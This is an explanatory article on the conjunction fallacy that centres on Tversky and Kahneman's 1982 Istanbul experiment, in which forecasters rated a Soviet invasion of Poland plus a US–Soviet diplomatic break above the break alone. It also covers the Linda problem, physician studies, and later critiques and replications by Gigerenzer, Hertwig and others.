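# The Russia-invades-Poland study: the conjunction fallacy among professional forecasters

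## The conjunction rule and how it was tested

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. The name comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems, including professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Forecasters who estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations gave higher figures than colleagues who estimated the probability of the break alone.

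### The rule

Nobody in 1982 knew the true probability of a break in relations between Washington and Moscow, and arguably there wasn't one. Two people with different information can reasonably give the same event different probabilities, but probability theory limits how one person's probabilities can fit together. Psychologists can therefore use the conjunction rule to show that someone's judgments are inconsistent even when nobody knows the right answer.

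Take two events, A and B, and write "A and B" (their conjunction) for the event that both happen. The conjunction rule is then

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The derivation takes one line. Whenever B happens, it happens either with A or without A, never both, so

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A).

The last term is a probability, so it cannot be negative, and P(A and B) therefore cannot be larger than P(B). The same reasoning with A and B swapped gives P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

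For example, B might cover 20 of 100 equally likely cases and A might cover 50. If A and B are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other, then A occurs in half of B's cases, and "A and B" has a probability of 10%. If A and B tend to occur together, A might occur in 18 of B's 20 cases, which raises the probability of the conjunction to 18%. Even if A occurs in all of B's cases, that probability only reaches 20%, the same as B's.

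The conjunction rule doesn't require events to be independent, but people often defend it with an argument that does. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, explain that one finds P(A and B) by multiplying P(A) by P(B). That is true only of independent events, and an invasion of Poland and a diplomatic crisis are not independent. Their other example doesn't rely on independence. A red queen is less likely than a queen to come off the top of a deck because every red queen is a queen. Tversky and Kahneman explain the rule using an event's extension, the set of possible cases it covers. The extension of "A and B" lies inside the extension of B. *From is to ought, and back* points out that the rule also holds regardless of what the person judging knows. Extra information can change both probabilities, but it cannot reverse their order.

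### Representativeness and availability

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people break this simple rule because they mostly make an easier assessment instead of counting cases. That assessment comes to them more or less automatically and shapes their judgment of probability. Psychologists call such a shortcut a heuristic.

One such assessment is representativeness, which is how well an outcome fits one's picture of the person or process that would produce it. It is a reasonable guide, since typical things are usually common. But an outcome can seem typical and still be rare. For example, a weight near the middle of the range seems typical, but very few people fall within any one-pound band. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 105 Stanford undergraduates which was more representative of a female Stanford student, 68% chose weighing between 124 and 125 pounds over weighing more than 135. They asked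 another 102 students which group was larger, and 78% chose the women over 135 pounds.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) point out in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* that a blue square can be more similar to a blue circle than to a circle. The word "blue" adds a feature that the square shares, which increases the resemblance, but it also excludes every circle that isn't blue. Adding a detail can therefore make a description fit better while reducing the number of cases that match it, and it can never increase that number.

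The other shortcut is availability, which Tversky and Kahneman defined in *Availability* (1973) as the ease with which relevant instances come to mind. In a later demonstration, they gave students at the University of British Columbia 60 seconds to list seven-letter words ending in "-ing" or seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter "-ing" word has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second list should have been at least as easy to fill. Students produced an average of 6.4 words for "-ing" and 2.9 for the larger class. Other students estimated how many words of each kind they would find in four pages of a novel, and their median answers were 13.4 and 4.7. People can recall words by their endings much more easily than by their sixth letter. Neither heuristic includes a step for checking whether one class contains another.

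### Linda

The best-known example concerns a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman gave this sketch to 142 undergraduates and asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second statement. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be true unless the first is.

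There is fairly good evidence that representativeness caused the error in the Linda problem. A separate group of 88 students ranked statements about Linda by how much she resembled the typical member of each class, and 85% put "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" next and "bank teller" last of the three. Across all eight statements, the average ranking by resemblance and the average ranking by probability correlated at 0.98. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule, so the students evidently understood the word "and" when there was no sketch for "feminist" to match.

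Attempts to talk students out of the answer had mixed success. Of 58 students, 65% found an argument from resemblance more convincing than the correct argument, that some bank tellers are not feminists and Linda could be one of them. When students were asked which statement they would bet on for $10, the share choosing the conjunction fell to 56%. Statistical training reduced the error more. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated both statements on a nine-point scale, 36% rated the conjunction higher, compared with 82% of untrained undergraduates.

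### Errors and fallacies

The conclusions an experiment can support depend heavily on whether each respondent sees both statements. In a direct test, the same person judges both the conjunction and its part. In an indirect test, one group judges the conjunction, another judges the part, and the researcher compares the groups. No individual in an indirect test contradicts himself, because each judges only one of the statements. But if the groups are alike apart from the question, the researcher can infer from a violation that people of this kind hold inconsistent estimates.

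Tversky and Kahneman call a violation that shows up only between groups a conjunction error. They reserve "conjunction fallacy" for direct comparisons in which someone ranks "A and B" above B. The Istanbul experiment tested the rule indirectly, between groups, so by their definitions the forecasters produced a conjunction error.

Tversky and Kahneman began with indirect tests and expected fewer violations once people could see both statements, but this did not happen. In one set of studies, respondents ranked eight statements about Linda, or about a dull accountant named Bill, with the conjunction and its parts scattered among five fillers. The overall violation rate was 88%. Even doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability ranked Linda the feminist bank teller above Linda the bank teller 85% of the time. Training therefore helped when people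 saw only the two statements, but not in the indirect versions or when the pair was hidden in a list. This is consistent with the idea that trained people keep the same intuition but learn a rule they can use to override it when something prompts them to.

"Fallacy" is a strong word, and Tversky and Kahneman attach conditions to it. They mean it as a psychological hypothesis about the people who gave the answer. Most of those people, after a suitable explanation, should be willing to accept that

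1. the error was not trivial, and they would probably have made it again on similar problems;
2. it was conceptual, and not just a slip or a matter of wording;
3. they should have known the right answer, or a way to find it.

Someone who had merely misunderstood the question would not accept the second condition. One of Tversky and Kahneman's own early problems shows how such a misunderstanding can arise. Respondents thought that a description of an athletic young man fitted a gym teacher better than a teacher, and said that he was more likely to be a gym teacher. Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule, but many people use "teacher" to mean a classroom teacher, so Tversky and Kahneman did not count the answer as a clear fallacy.

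To see whether people accepted the three conditions, Tversky and Kahneman interviewed 36 graduate students who had taken part, for the 1981 report. More than two thirds said they had ranked the conjunction higher, gave some version of resemblance as their reason, and agreed on reflection that they had been wrong. Only one claimed to have misread the question. This evidence is decent but not overwhelming, because it is awkward to disagree with a professor who has just explained your mistake, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge in the report that the interview may have pushed people toward the rule. Critics have since argued over the wording of such problems and whether asking for frequencies removes the effect.

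### Physicians

Tversky and Kahneman also tested experts in their own field. They gave short case histories to 103 internists in the Boston area. One described a 55-year-old woman with blood clots in the lung after a gallbladder operation. The physicians ranked six entries, each a symptom or a pair of symptoms, by the probability that she would experience them. One entry was partial paralysis, which is very unusual with this condition. Another was partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom.

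In the direct tests, the physicians ranked the pair of symptoms above the unusual symptom alone in 91% of cases on average, ranging from 73% to 100% across five problems.

The instructions reminded physicians that the patient could have more than one of the listed conditions. This was meant to stop them from reading "partial paralysis" as partial paralysis and nothing else, in which case adding shortness of breath could make the entry more probable. Tversky and Kahneman then asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken a symptom to be the only one the patient had or one among others, and 60 said one among others. Another 24 physicians, mostly hospital residents, discussed their own violations as a group. They did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

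Later studies of doctors also found that violations are common, but the cause is less clear. In *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, 68.6% of the residents broke the rule on a clinical problem. In *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022) asked 215 physicians about outcomes that required two steps, such as a badly positioned baby turning and then being delivered normally. They scored 78.1% of the physicians as committing the fallacy, though their criterion was looser than the 1983 one because it also counted most estimates that only equalled one of the components. Still, asking for the two components first barely helped, and only one physician gave an overall figure that matched the product of the two steps' probabilities. Neither step was atypical for the case, so Arkes and colleagues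 doubt that representativeness explains their result. They suspect that many physicians don't know how to combine probabilities, or don't notice when they should.

### A bet on a die

That leaves the word "probable". Maybe people hear it as "plausible" or "fitting", and give a sensible answer to a question that the experimenter did not mean to ask. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a game that never used the word. A die has four green faces and two red ones. Someone will roll it 20 times and write down the colors. The player picks one of three sequences and wins $25 if it appears somewhere on successive rolls:

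1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

Sequence 2 (GRGRRR) is sequence 1 (RGRRR) with an extra G in front. Any 20 rolls that contain GRGRRR therefore also contain RGRRR, so a bet on the short sequence wins whenever a bet on the long one does. RGRRR can appear without GRGRRR, either because the roll before it was red or because it started on the first roll. The short sequence wins about one time in eight and the long one about one time in twelve.

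The longer sequence looks like the better bet, though, because the die favors green and GRGRRR has two greens in six rolls, while RGRRR has one in five. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose GRGRRR, as did 62% of those who only imagined the prize. In a variant with the extra G at the end, 63% preferred RGRRRG to RGRRR, even though the first five letters are identical and the shorter bet therefore wins before the longer one can.

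The players seem to have missed that one sequence contained the other, and in informal interviews few of them had noticed it. When Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 other students both the containment argument and the argument from the proportion of greens, 76% chose the containment argument, which is correct. The players' choices cannot be explained by a quirk in the meaning of "probable", or of "and", which the problem did not contain.

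## The 1982 experiment with forecasters in Istanbul

In the summer of 1982, a Russian invasion of Poland was a real possibility. The Soviet Union had sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and since 1980 the trade union Solidarity had become a mass movement against Poland's communist government. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the CIA concluded in late 1980 that Soviet intervention was increasingly likely, and the next day President Carter sent the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, a message over the Hot Line. Poland's General Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981. Sidney Ploss, who wrote a study of Moscow's part in the crisis, notes that speculation about an invasion was widespread in the West and that Washington had no warning of martial law. The Soviet leadership had by then privately ruled out sending troops, but outside analysts could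 not have known this.

### Two versions of one question

Tversky and Kahneman had written in 1981 that they saw no good reason to think political analysts were immune to the conjunction effect. They had a chance to test professionals in July 1982, at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. The congress was the annual meeting of the International Institute of Forecasters, founded in 1981 to bring together decision makers, forecasters and researchers from management, engineering and the social and behavioral sciences.

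The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts employed by companies, universities or research institutes. Their jobs included forecasting and planning, and many had used scenarios in that work. So they were experts in forecasting, but not necessarily in Soviet foreign policy.

One group of forecasters estimated the probability of "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" between Washington and Moscow "sometime in 1983". The other group judged the same text with "a Russian invasion of Poland, and" in front of it. The second version joins the two events only with "and", leaving the reader to supply any causal connection. Each forecaster judged only one version, which makes this an indirect test.

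The forecasters chose from nine categories. The lowest was "less than .01%" and the highest was "50% or more", with steps at .1%, .5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 25% in between. This scale let them distinguish between small probabilities, which suits a question about an unlikely event, but its steps are coarse. A forecaster who thought the chance was .3% had to choose between .1% and .5%.

### Results

Tversky and Kahneman summarized each group's answers with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. For answers of .1%, 1% and 10%, the geometric mean is 1%, while the ordinary average is 3.7%. The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by large factors because a few high answers don't dominate it. In a group of 57 people, a single answer of 50% would add almost .9 percentage points to the ordinary average.

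The geometric mean of the estimates was .14% (about 1 in 700) for the suspension alone and .47% (about 1 in 210) for the invasion and suspension together. Tversky and Kahneman compared the two groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks everyone's answers together and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would usually make them. The difference was significant at p < .01, meaning that if the wording had no effect, a gap this large would appear less than once in a hundred experiments.

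The higher figure is about 3.4 times the lower one, though the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky speaks of "a factor of four, at least" in *Burdensome Details*. Even 3.4 understates the inconsistency. The two probabilities could be equal only if every suspension came with an invasion of Poland, and the superpowers had plenty of other things to fall out over. The coherent figure for the conjunction is the probability of a suspension multiplied by the share of suspensions that one expects to come with an invasion. If half of them would come without one, it is

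.14% × 1/2 = .07%,

and .47% is nearly seven times that. If only a fifth of suspensions would come with an invasion, the coherent figure is .028% and the gap is almost seventeenfold. Nobody asked the forecasters what share they expected, so nobody knows which of these numbers applies to them.

The gap looks much smaller on the response scale, though. The lower mean is just above the second category (.1%) and the higher one just below the third (.5%), so mentioning Poland moved the typical answer by about one category. Tversky and Kahneman also don't report what number they used for "less than .01%", and a geometric mean is sensitive to that choice. If a fifth of a group picked that category, counting it as .001% instead of .01% would cut the group's mean by more than a third. The choice doesn't affect the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the answers, so the direction of the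 effect is more certain than its exact size.

Two companion questions showed the same pattern. The forecasters also estimated the probability that US oil consumption would fall by 30% in 1983, either alone or together with "a dramatic increase in oil prices". Earlier, in April 1982, 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia had used the same scale to judge the probability of a deadly flood. Half rated a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half rated a California earthquake causing a flood that would drown as many.

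| Respondents | Outcome | Outcome alone | With a cause added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of US–Soviet relations | .14% | .47% (invasion of Poland) | 3.4 |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption | .22% | .36% (rise in oil prices) | 1.6 |
| Students | Flood drowning more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (California earthquake) | 1.4 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and Tversky and Kahneman mention that other problems in the student study had the same result. The Poland question, the best remembered of the three, also produced the largest effect.

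Tversky and Kahneman describe the Istanbul experiment in only a few paragraphs. They give the total number of forecasters, 115, but not the size of each group or how they decided who got which version. They don't report the spread of answers, so a reader can't tell whether most forecasters gave slightly higher figures for the conjunction or a minority gave much higher ones. No group judged the invasion by itself. Tversky and Kahneman also don't mention any debriefing, although they asked most of the physicians they tested how they had read the question, so the paper doesn't show whether the forecasters would have defended this conjunction error or admitted a mistake.

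### The 4% and 1% figures

Wikipedia has different numbers for what seems to be the same study. In its account, policy experts put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in diplomatic relations in the following year at 4% on average, while a second group put the break alone at 1%. Neither figure is in the 1983 article or in an earlier draft, the June 1983 preprint *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). The preprint has the same .47% and .14% as the article.

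The other natural place to look for the experiment is *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, a 1981 report by Tversky and Kahneman that they published as a book chapter under the same title in 1982. The report includes predictions of real events, but the respondents were 93 people without statistical training, who ranked events by probability without giving percentages. It prints two of the six questions. In the first, respondents were asked to suppose that the tennis player Björn Borg would reach the 1981 Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. In the second, 68% thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut federal money for local governments than to support unwed mothers.

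Rankings could not have produced averages of 4% and 1%, even if one of the other four questions had been about Poland. These respondents were also not policy experts, and the report is dated May 1981, fourteen months before the Istanbul congress.

Wikipedia's article on the conjunction fallacy already included the Poland example by January 2009, when an editor mentioned it on the article's talk page. No editor there gives a source for the percentages, and their origin remains unknown. They could be ordinary averages of the Istanbul answers, which would be higher than the geometric means of .47% and .14%, but this is a guess. Anyone citing the experiment should use those geometric means.

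### How a cause raises the estimate

The Linda problem works because "feminist" fits the description of Linda, whereas an invasion of Poland gives a reason for the other event. Tversky and Kahneman treat this as a separate source of the same error. They hypothesize that thinking about a possible cause together with its effect automatically gives people an impression of how strongly one leads to the other, and that this impression biases their judgment of probability.

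The probability of two events can be written as

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where P(B given A) is the conditional probability of B, meaning how likely B is if A happens. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 2% chance and thinks that an invasion would lead to a suspension of relations one time in four. The conjunction then has a probability of .5%, close to what the Istanbul group said. There is nothing strange about that estimate taken alone. But the same forecaster must also give the suspension at least .5%, because the invasion route already contributes that much.

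Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge the probability of B given A than the probability that both will happen. Whether Washington would break off relations if Russia invaded Poland is a fairly easy question, and the answer is much higher than the probability of both events. They think this conditional probability acts as an anchor, pulling the estimate toward itself even when the person doesn't intend to use it. They do not suggest that the forecasters deliberately answered the easier question. They compare the effect to a picture in which two objects take up the same amount of paper but one seems farther away. People correctly see the distant object as larger in real life, but it also looks larger to them on the paper.

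The best evidence for the causal link comes from a problem about heart attacks. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 undergraduates about a health survey of men in British Columbia. They asked whether it was more probable that Mr. F., a randomly chosen participant, had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. Although the two statements appeared side by side, 58% chose the second.

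They then gave 90 people a version with two unrelated men, who chose between Mr. F. having had a heart attack, and Mr. F. having had a heart attack and Mr. G. being over 55. Errors fell to 29%. Mr. G. is as likely to be over 55 as Mr. F. was, so the probabilities of the separate parts hadn't changed. If people simply averaged a low probability (a heart attack) with a higher one (being over 55), they should have made as many errors as before. But one man's age no longer helped to explain the other man's illness. That link therefore seems to account for about half of the errors, and something else, perhaps averaging or carelessness, must account for the rest.

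Averaging can't fully explain the fallacy. Another problem described Peter, a college runner whose best mile that season was 4:06. Of 96 students, 48% thought he was more likely to both run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one. Averaging the two probabilities couldn't produce that answer, because an average can't be higher than both numbers.

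People may break the conjunction rule because they read "A and B" as "B, if A". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking students to estimate percentages for the men in a survey. On average, students estimated that 18% of the men had had a heart attack and that 30% were over 55 and had had one. A new group answered the conditional question, estimating what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their mean was 59%. The students who had broken the conjunction rule gave a mean of only 45% for the conjunction. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that these students were not simply answering the conditional question. An anchor that pulls estimates only part of the way would fit the result, but a mean of 45% could also come from a mixture of students who misread the question and students who didn't.

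The anchoring account implies that people's estimate for the conjunction is too high. But Tversky and Kahneman also use another explanation, in which the estimate for the outcome alone is too low because people haven't thought of the ways it could happen. They describe the California earthquake as a reminder that something could cause a devastating flood. They suspect that the oil effect was small because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices, even when the question doesn't mention them.

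Answers to a problem about a murder fit this second explanation. Students ranked accusations against a secretive businessman, including that he had killed an employee. Only 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. In another group, which read that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more likely when the motive is a reasonable explanation, is fairly likely on its own, and doesn't come to mind immediately.

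The reminder and the causal link could both have affected the forecasts in Istanbul, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A forecaster who saw only the suspension question may never have thought of Poland. In the Mr. F. problem, however, everyone read both statements, so they could use the reminder about age when judging either one. The reminder explanation is therefore less convincing there, and the causal link probably explains more of the error.

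In 2011, an editor on the Wikipedia talk page made this mistake. The editor supposed that there was a 1% chance of a break in relations, a 50% chance of an invasion, and a 90% chance of a break if there was an invasion. The conjunction then has a 45% chance, which the editor took as proof that it could be more likely than the break alone. But a 45% chance of both an invasion and a break means at least a 45% chance of a break, so the 1% was really an estimate of the chance of a break if Russia did not invade.

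### Scenarios

Forecasters often use scenarios, which are stories about how one event might lead to another. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or help set bounds on its probability. But they object to relying on scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

The first concerns outcomes that can come about in many different ways. A plan usually succeeds through a series of steps that are each likely to go well, which makes success easy to picture. It can fail through any one of many unlikely mishaps, and no single story covers them all. A plan with 13 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, works only about 51% of the time. But someone imagining the plan will find each step likely to go well and any particular failure improbable.

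The second warning is that people can commit the conjunction error by judging a detailed scenario of causally linked events more probable than some of those events alone. An attorney who guesses at a missing motive may make a case more coherent and therefore more persuasive, and a political analyst can do the same for a forecast by adding a plausible cause. Each addition can only lower the probability that the whole account is true.

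## Whether the forecasters made a mistake: rival explanations and later experiments

No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each saw only one version of the question. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and a leading critic of Tversky and Kahneman, argues in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) that the conjunction fallacy is an inconsistency within one person's beliefs, which a difference between two groups doesn't show. He was discussing a two-group version of the Linda problem, but the point applies equally to the Poland question.

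Tversky and Kahneman think two-group tests may be more realistic, because a political analyst normally concentrates on one event without being prompted to compare it with a more specific one. They admit the test is hard to pass, since even a sophisticated forecaster can't easily ensure that no special case of an event would seem more likely than the event itself. This difficulty makes the error more forgivable, but if the two groups knew the same things, their estimates can't both have been good.

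Gigerenzer also objects to using probability theory as a standard for one-off events. Some statisticians hold that it applies only to repeated events, and the events of 1983 could not be repeated. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that most people would call a person more likely to die within a year than within a week. Gigerenzer answered that someone might sensibly choose "within a week" for a patient close to death, if they took the choice to be between the next week and the rest of the year. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* gives a milder reading of his position, in which he accepts that there are standards for single cases but complains that psychologists have been dogmatic about what they are. The objection is an awkward defense for professional forecasters, because if one-off events have no probabilities, every answer on the Istanbul scale was as good as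 any other.

### Other readings of the question

People may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist" when it appears next to "feminist bank teller". Gigerenzer cites studies in which about 20 to 50% of participants seem to have read it that way. Tversky and Kahneman tried to prevent this reading by describing Linda in the first statement as a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist. Of 75 students, 57% still rated the conjunction more likely, and only 16% rated it less likely.

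They also checked how people read the problem about Borg's Wimbledon final. They showed 56 other students possible set-by-set results and asked which predictions each result fitted. Almost all the students said that a match Borg won after losing the first set fitted "Borg will lose the first set", so they had not taken the statement to mean that he would lose the match too.

The forecasters had no second statement to contrast with the first. Still, some of them may have taken "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" to mean a suspension out of the blue, with no invasion behind it. The two groups' answers would then be consistent. The total probability of a suspension would be

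.14% + .47% = .61%,

and about three quarters of suspensions would come with an invasion of Poland, which is not a crazy view for 1982. But nothing in the question excluded any cause, and a professional asked about an event "sometime in 1983" should count every way it could happen.

Other forecasters may have estimated the chance of a suspension if Russia invaded, rather than the chance of both events. The answers about heart attacks suggest that not everyone who breaks the conjunction rule makes this substitution, and the Istanbul figure of .47% looks too low for it. It would mean that an invasion of Poland had less than a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a suspension. A low estimate was defensible, since the United States had kept up relations with Moscow after the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but this one is very low.

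A minority could have misread the question, though. Suppose that 23% of the group answered the conditional question with 25%, and that the rest answered like the forecasters who never saw Poland mentioned. The group's geometric mean, in percent, would be

.14^0.77 × 25^0.23 ≈ .46,

almost exactly the published figure. Without the spread of answers, nobody can rule this out.

### Poland as a hint

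A kinder explanation is that the question gave one group useful information. Suppose that an invasion of Poland is the one fairly likely cause of a break in relations, and that hardly anyone thinks of it unprompted. Forecasters who read about it see that it could happen. They reasonably give a higher probability than colleagues who failed to imagine it, and neither group has made a logical error.

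Still, either the first group's estimate for a suspension was too low, or the second group's estimate for the conjunction was too high, or both. Tversky and Kahneman take roughly this view. They call the conjunction error a symptom of a more general tendency to overestimate events that come easily to mind or fit one's picture of the situation, and to underestimate others. On that view, it doesn't much matter which group was further off.

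The forecasters probably had not forgotten the crisis in Poland by July 1982, seven months after the declaration of martial law, but they may not have thought of it when a questionnaire asked about diplomatic relations.

In one version of the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman had separate groups rate one statement each on a nine-point probability scale, after the same filler item. "Bank teller" averaged 3.3, "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.9, and the conjunction averaged 4.5. The first two statements describe the same event, so mentioning feminism without asserting it produced half of the total increase. A third group in Istanbul, asked about a suspension "whether or not Russia invades Poland", would have helped to separate the effect of mentioning an invasion from the rest of the increase.

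Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a more general account of such effects in 1994, which they called support theory. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If H is the description someone is judging and K is its alternative, then

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(K)),

where s, the support, is how strong the evidence for a description seems. Suppose that H covers two separate possibilities, H₁ and H₂. Support theory says that

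s(H) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

Spelling out the possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking, therefore tends to raise the judged probability. "A suspension because of Poland or for some other reason" should seem more likely than "a suspension". The inequality doesn't require s(H) to be at least as large as s(H₁), so it also allows the stranger result in Istanbul, where one route to a suspension got a higher probability than all routes together.

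Unpacking can also make estimates worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future and then tended to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. If the scenarios had only reminded them of possibilities they had overlooked, the totals should not have exceeded 100%. So the forecasters who read about Poland were not necessarily the better informed group.

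Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) take the idea of information much further in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*. They argue that the conjunction rule assumes all observers share the same knowledge, but that people in everyday life expect to learn from what happens. They propose measuring an event's "subjective likelihood" by how little it would surprise someone. On this measure, four heads followed by two tails can have a higher subjective likelihood than four heads alone, because a run of only heads suggests a biased coin.

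This is a reasonable account of surprise, but the forecasters were asked about probability. Tversky and Kahneman had already considered surprise and pointed out that betting on the less surprising outcome would be absurd in such a case, since four heads followed by two tails can't happen without four heads. Learning matters to the Istanbul result in a more modest way. If reading about Poland taught one group something, the two groups made their estimates from different knowledge, and the conjunction rule doesn't apply between them, though it still applies to each forecaster's own beliefs after he has read the question.

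### The meaning of "probable"

In ordinary conversation, a less probable statement is often more useful. "Inflation will be between 3% and 12%" is more likely to be true than "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%", but it is less informative. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a speaker who is unsure of the truth may follow a "maxim of value", choosing the message with the highest expected value, which is its value if true multiplied by its probability of being true. A speaker who is asked what Linda is doing these days could therefore sensibly answer "feminist bank teller" rather than "bank teller".

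They don't think this fully explains the fallacy, because people told to rank statements by probability are unlikely to rank them by usefulness, and people also break the conjunction rule when they give numerical estimates or place bets. The Istanbul forecasters were giving numerical estimates, not choosing which forecast to offer, so the maxim of value does little to explain their answers.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, blamed the word "probability" for the fallacy. They gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule, and then asked them to explain the word to an imaginary participant who was a non-native speaker of German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Twelve of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation.

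To explain why students take "probable" this way, Hertwig and Gigerenzer draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect whatever a speaker tells them to be relevant. If the word has its mathematical meaning, they argue, the sketch of Linda is irrelevant, so students look for a meaning that makes use of it. In a second study, they gave students another use for the sketch by first asking how typical Linda was of each group. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud.

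These effects are large, but the argument has weak points. The sketch was relevant to mathematical probability too, because it is good evidence about whether Linda is a feminist, which was one of the statements students had to rank. The most common explanation of "probability" was "possibility", which doesn't excuse the answer, because if it is possible for Linda to be a feminist bank teller, it is possible for her to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman note that the conjunction rule also holds in possibility theory and several other alternatives to standard probability.

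Hertwig and Gigerenzer also offer an explanation for the die game, in which most players bet on GRGRRR over RGRRR. Players may have thought that the order of the colors didn't matter. If it didn't, the longer sequence would be the better bet, because two greens in six rolls have a probability of about 8%, compared with 4% for one green in five.

Little of this applies to the Istanbul study. The question included no sketch that the forecasters had to interpret as relevant, and they answered in percentages on a scale that went down to "less than .01%". Someone who chose .5% on that scale was probably not judging how good the story was.

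### Counting cases

Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found a way to reduce the error. In the health survey about age and heart attacks, 65% of students broke the rule when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated numbers of men in a sample of 100. Asking first for the number of men over 55 cut the rate to 11%. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that counting individuals helps people see that one group is part of the other.

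Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested whether mentioning a definite number of people reduces the error, or whether, as they proposed, "how many" is less ambiguous than "probability". When students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, 13% broke the conjunction rule. Describing a single Linda and leaving out the number 200 made little difference (16%). But when the question kept the 200 women and asked for the probability that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, 67% broke the rule. The wording therefore seems to matter more than the mention of a definite number of people, at least in the Linda problem.

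Kahneman and Tversky tested frequency judgments again in their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer. Students who judged both groups of women mostly obeyed the conjunction rule, but when separate groups of students judged them, the average estimate was higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers". Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed that frequencies make every error disappear, and complained that representativeness was too vague to predict when errors would disappear. He compared such explanations to Rorschach inkblots, in which a researcher can see whatever he wishes.

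Ralph Hertwig made the more specific objection that "and" doesn't always refer to people who belong to both groups. "We invited friends and colleagues", for example, doesn't mean that every guest was both. In an experiment in Munich, he found that students put an average of 132 women out of 1,000 in the group "bank tellers", 337 in "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 in "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

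Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The result was Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Different students judged different descriptions, as in Istanbul, and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda each one fitted. Hertwig expected the effect to vanish with the phrase "and are", as in "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman expected it to remain. The first experiment included one filler item for comparison, the second none, and the third five. These were the average estimates for Linda:

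| Description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined to "feminists" by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman's prediction for "and are" was right in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's was right in the second. Neither had expected the fillers to matter so much. Kahneman argued that comparing items encourages people to think in stereotypes, while a single item makes them read more carefully. Hertwig pointed out that adding five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the "and are" estimate almost unchanged, so the choice of fillers could make the effect appear or disappear. In the first experiment, there was no effect for a second character, a bohemian named James.

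In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with 1,032 participants. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. The effect appeared for Linda but not for James, and the replication did not support the idea that an ambiguous "and" was responsible.

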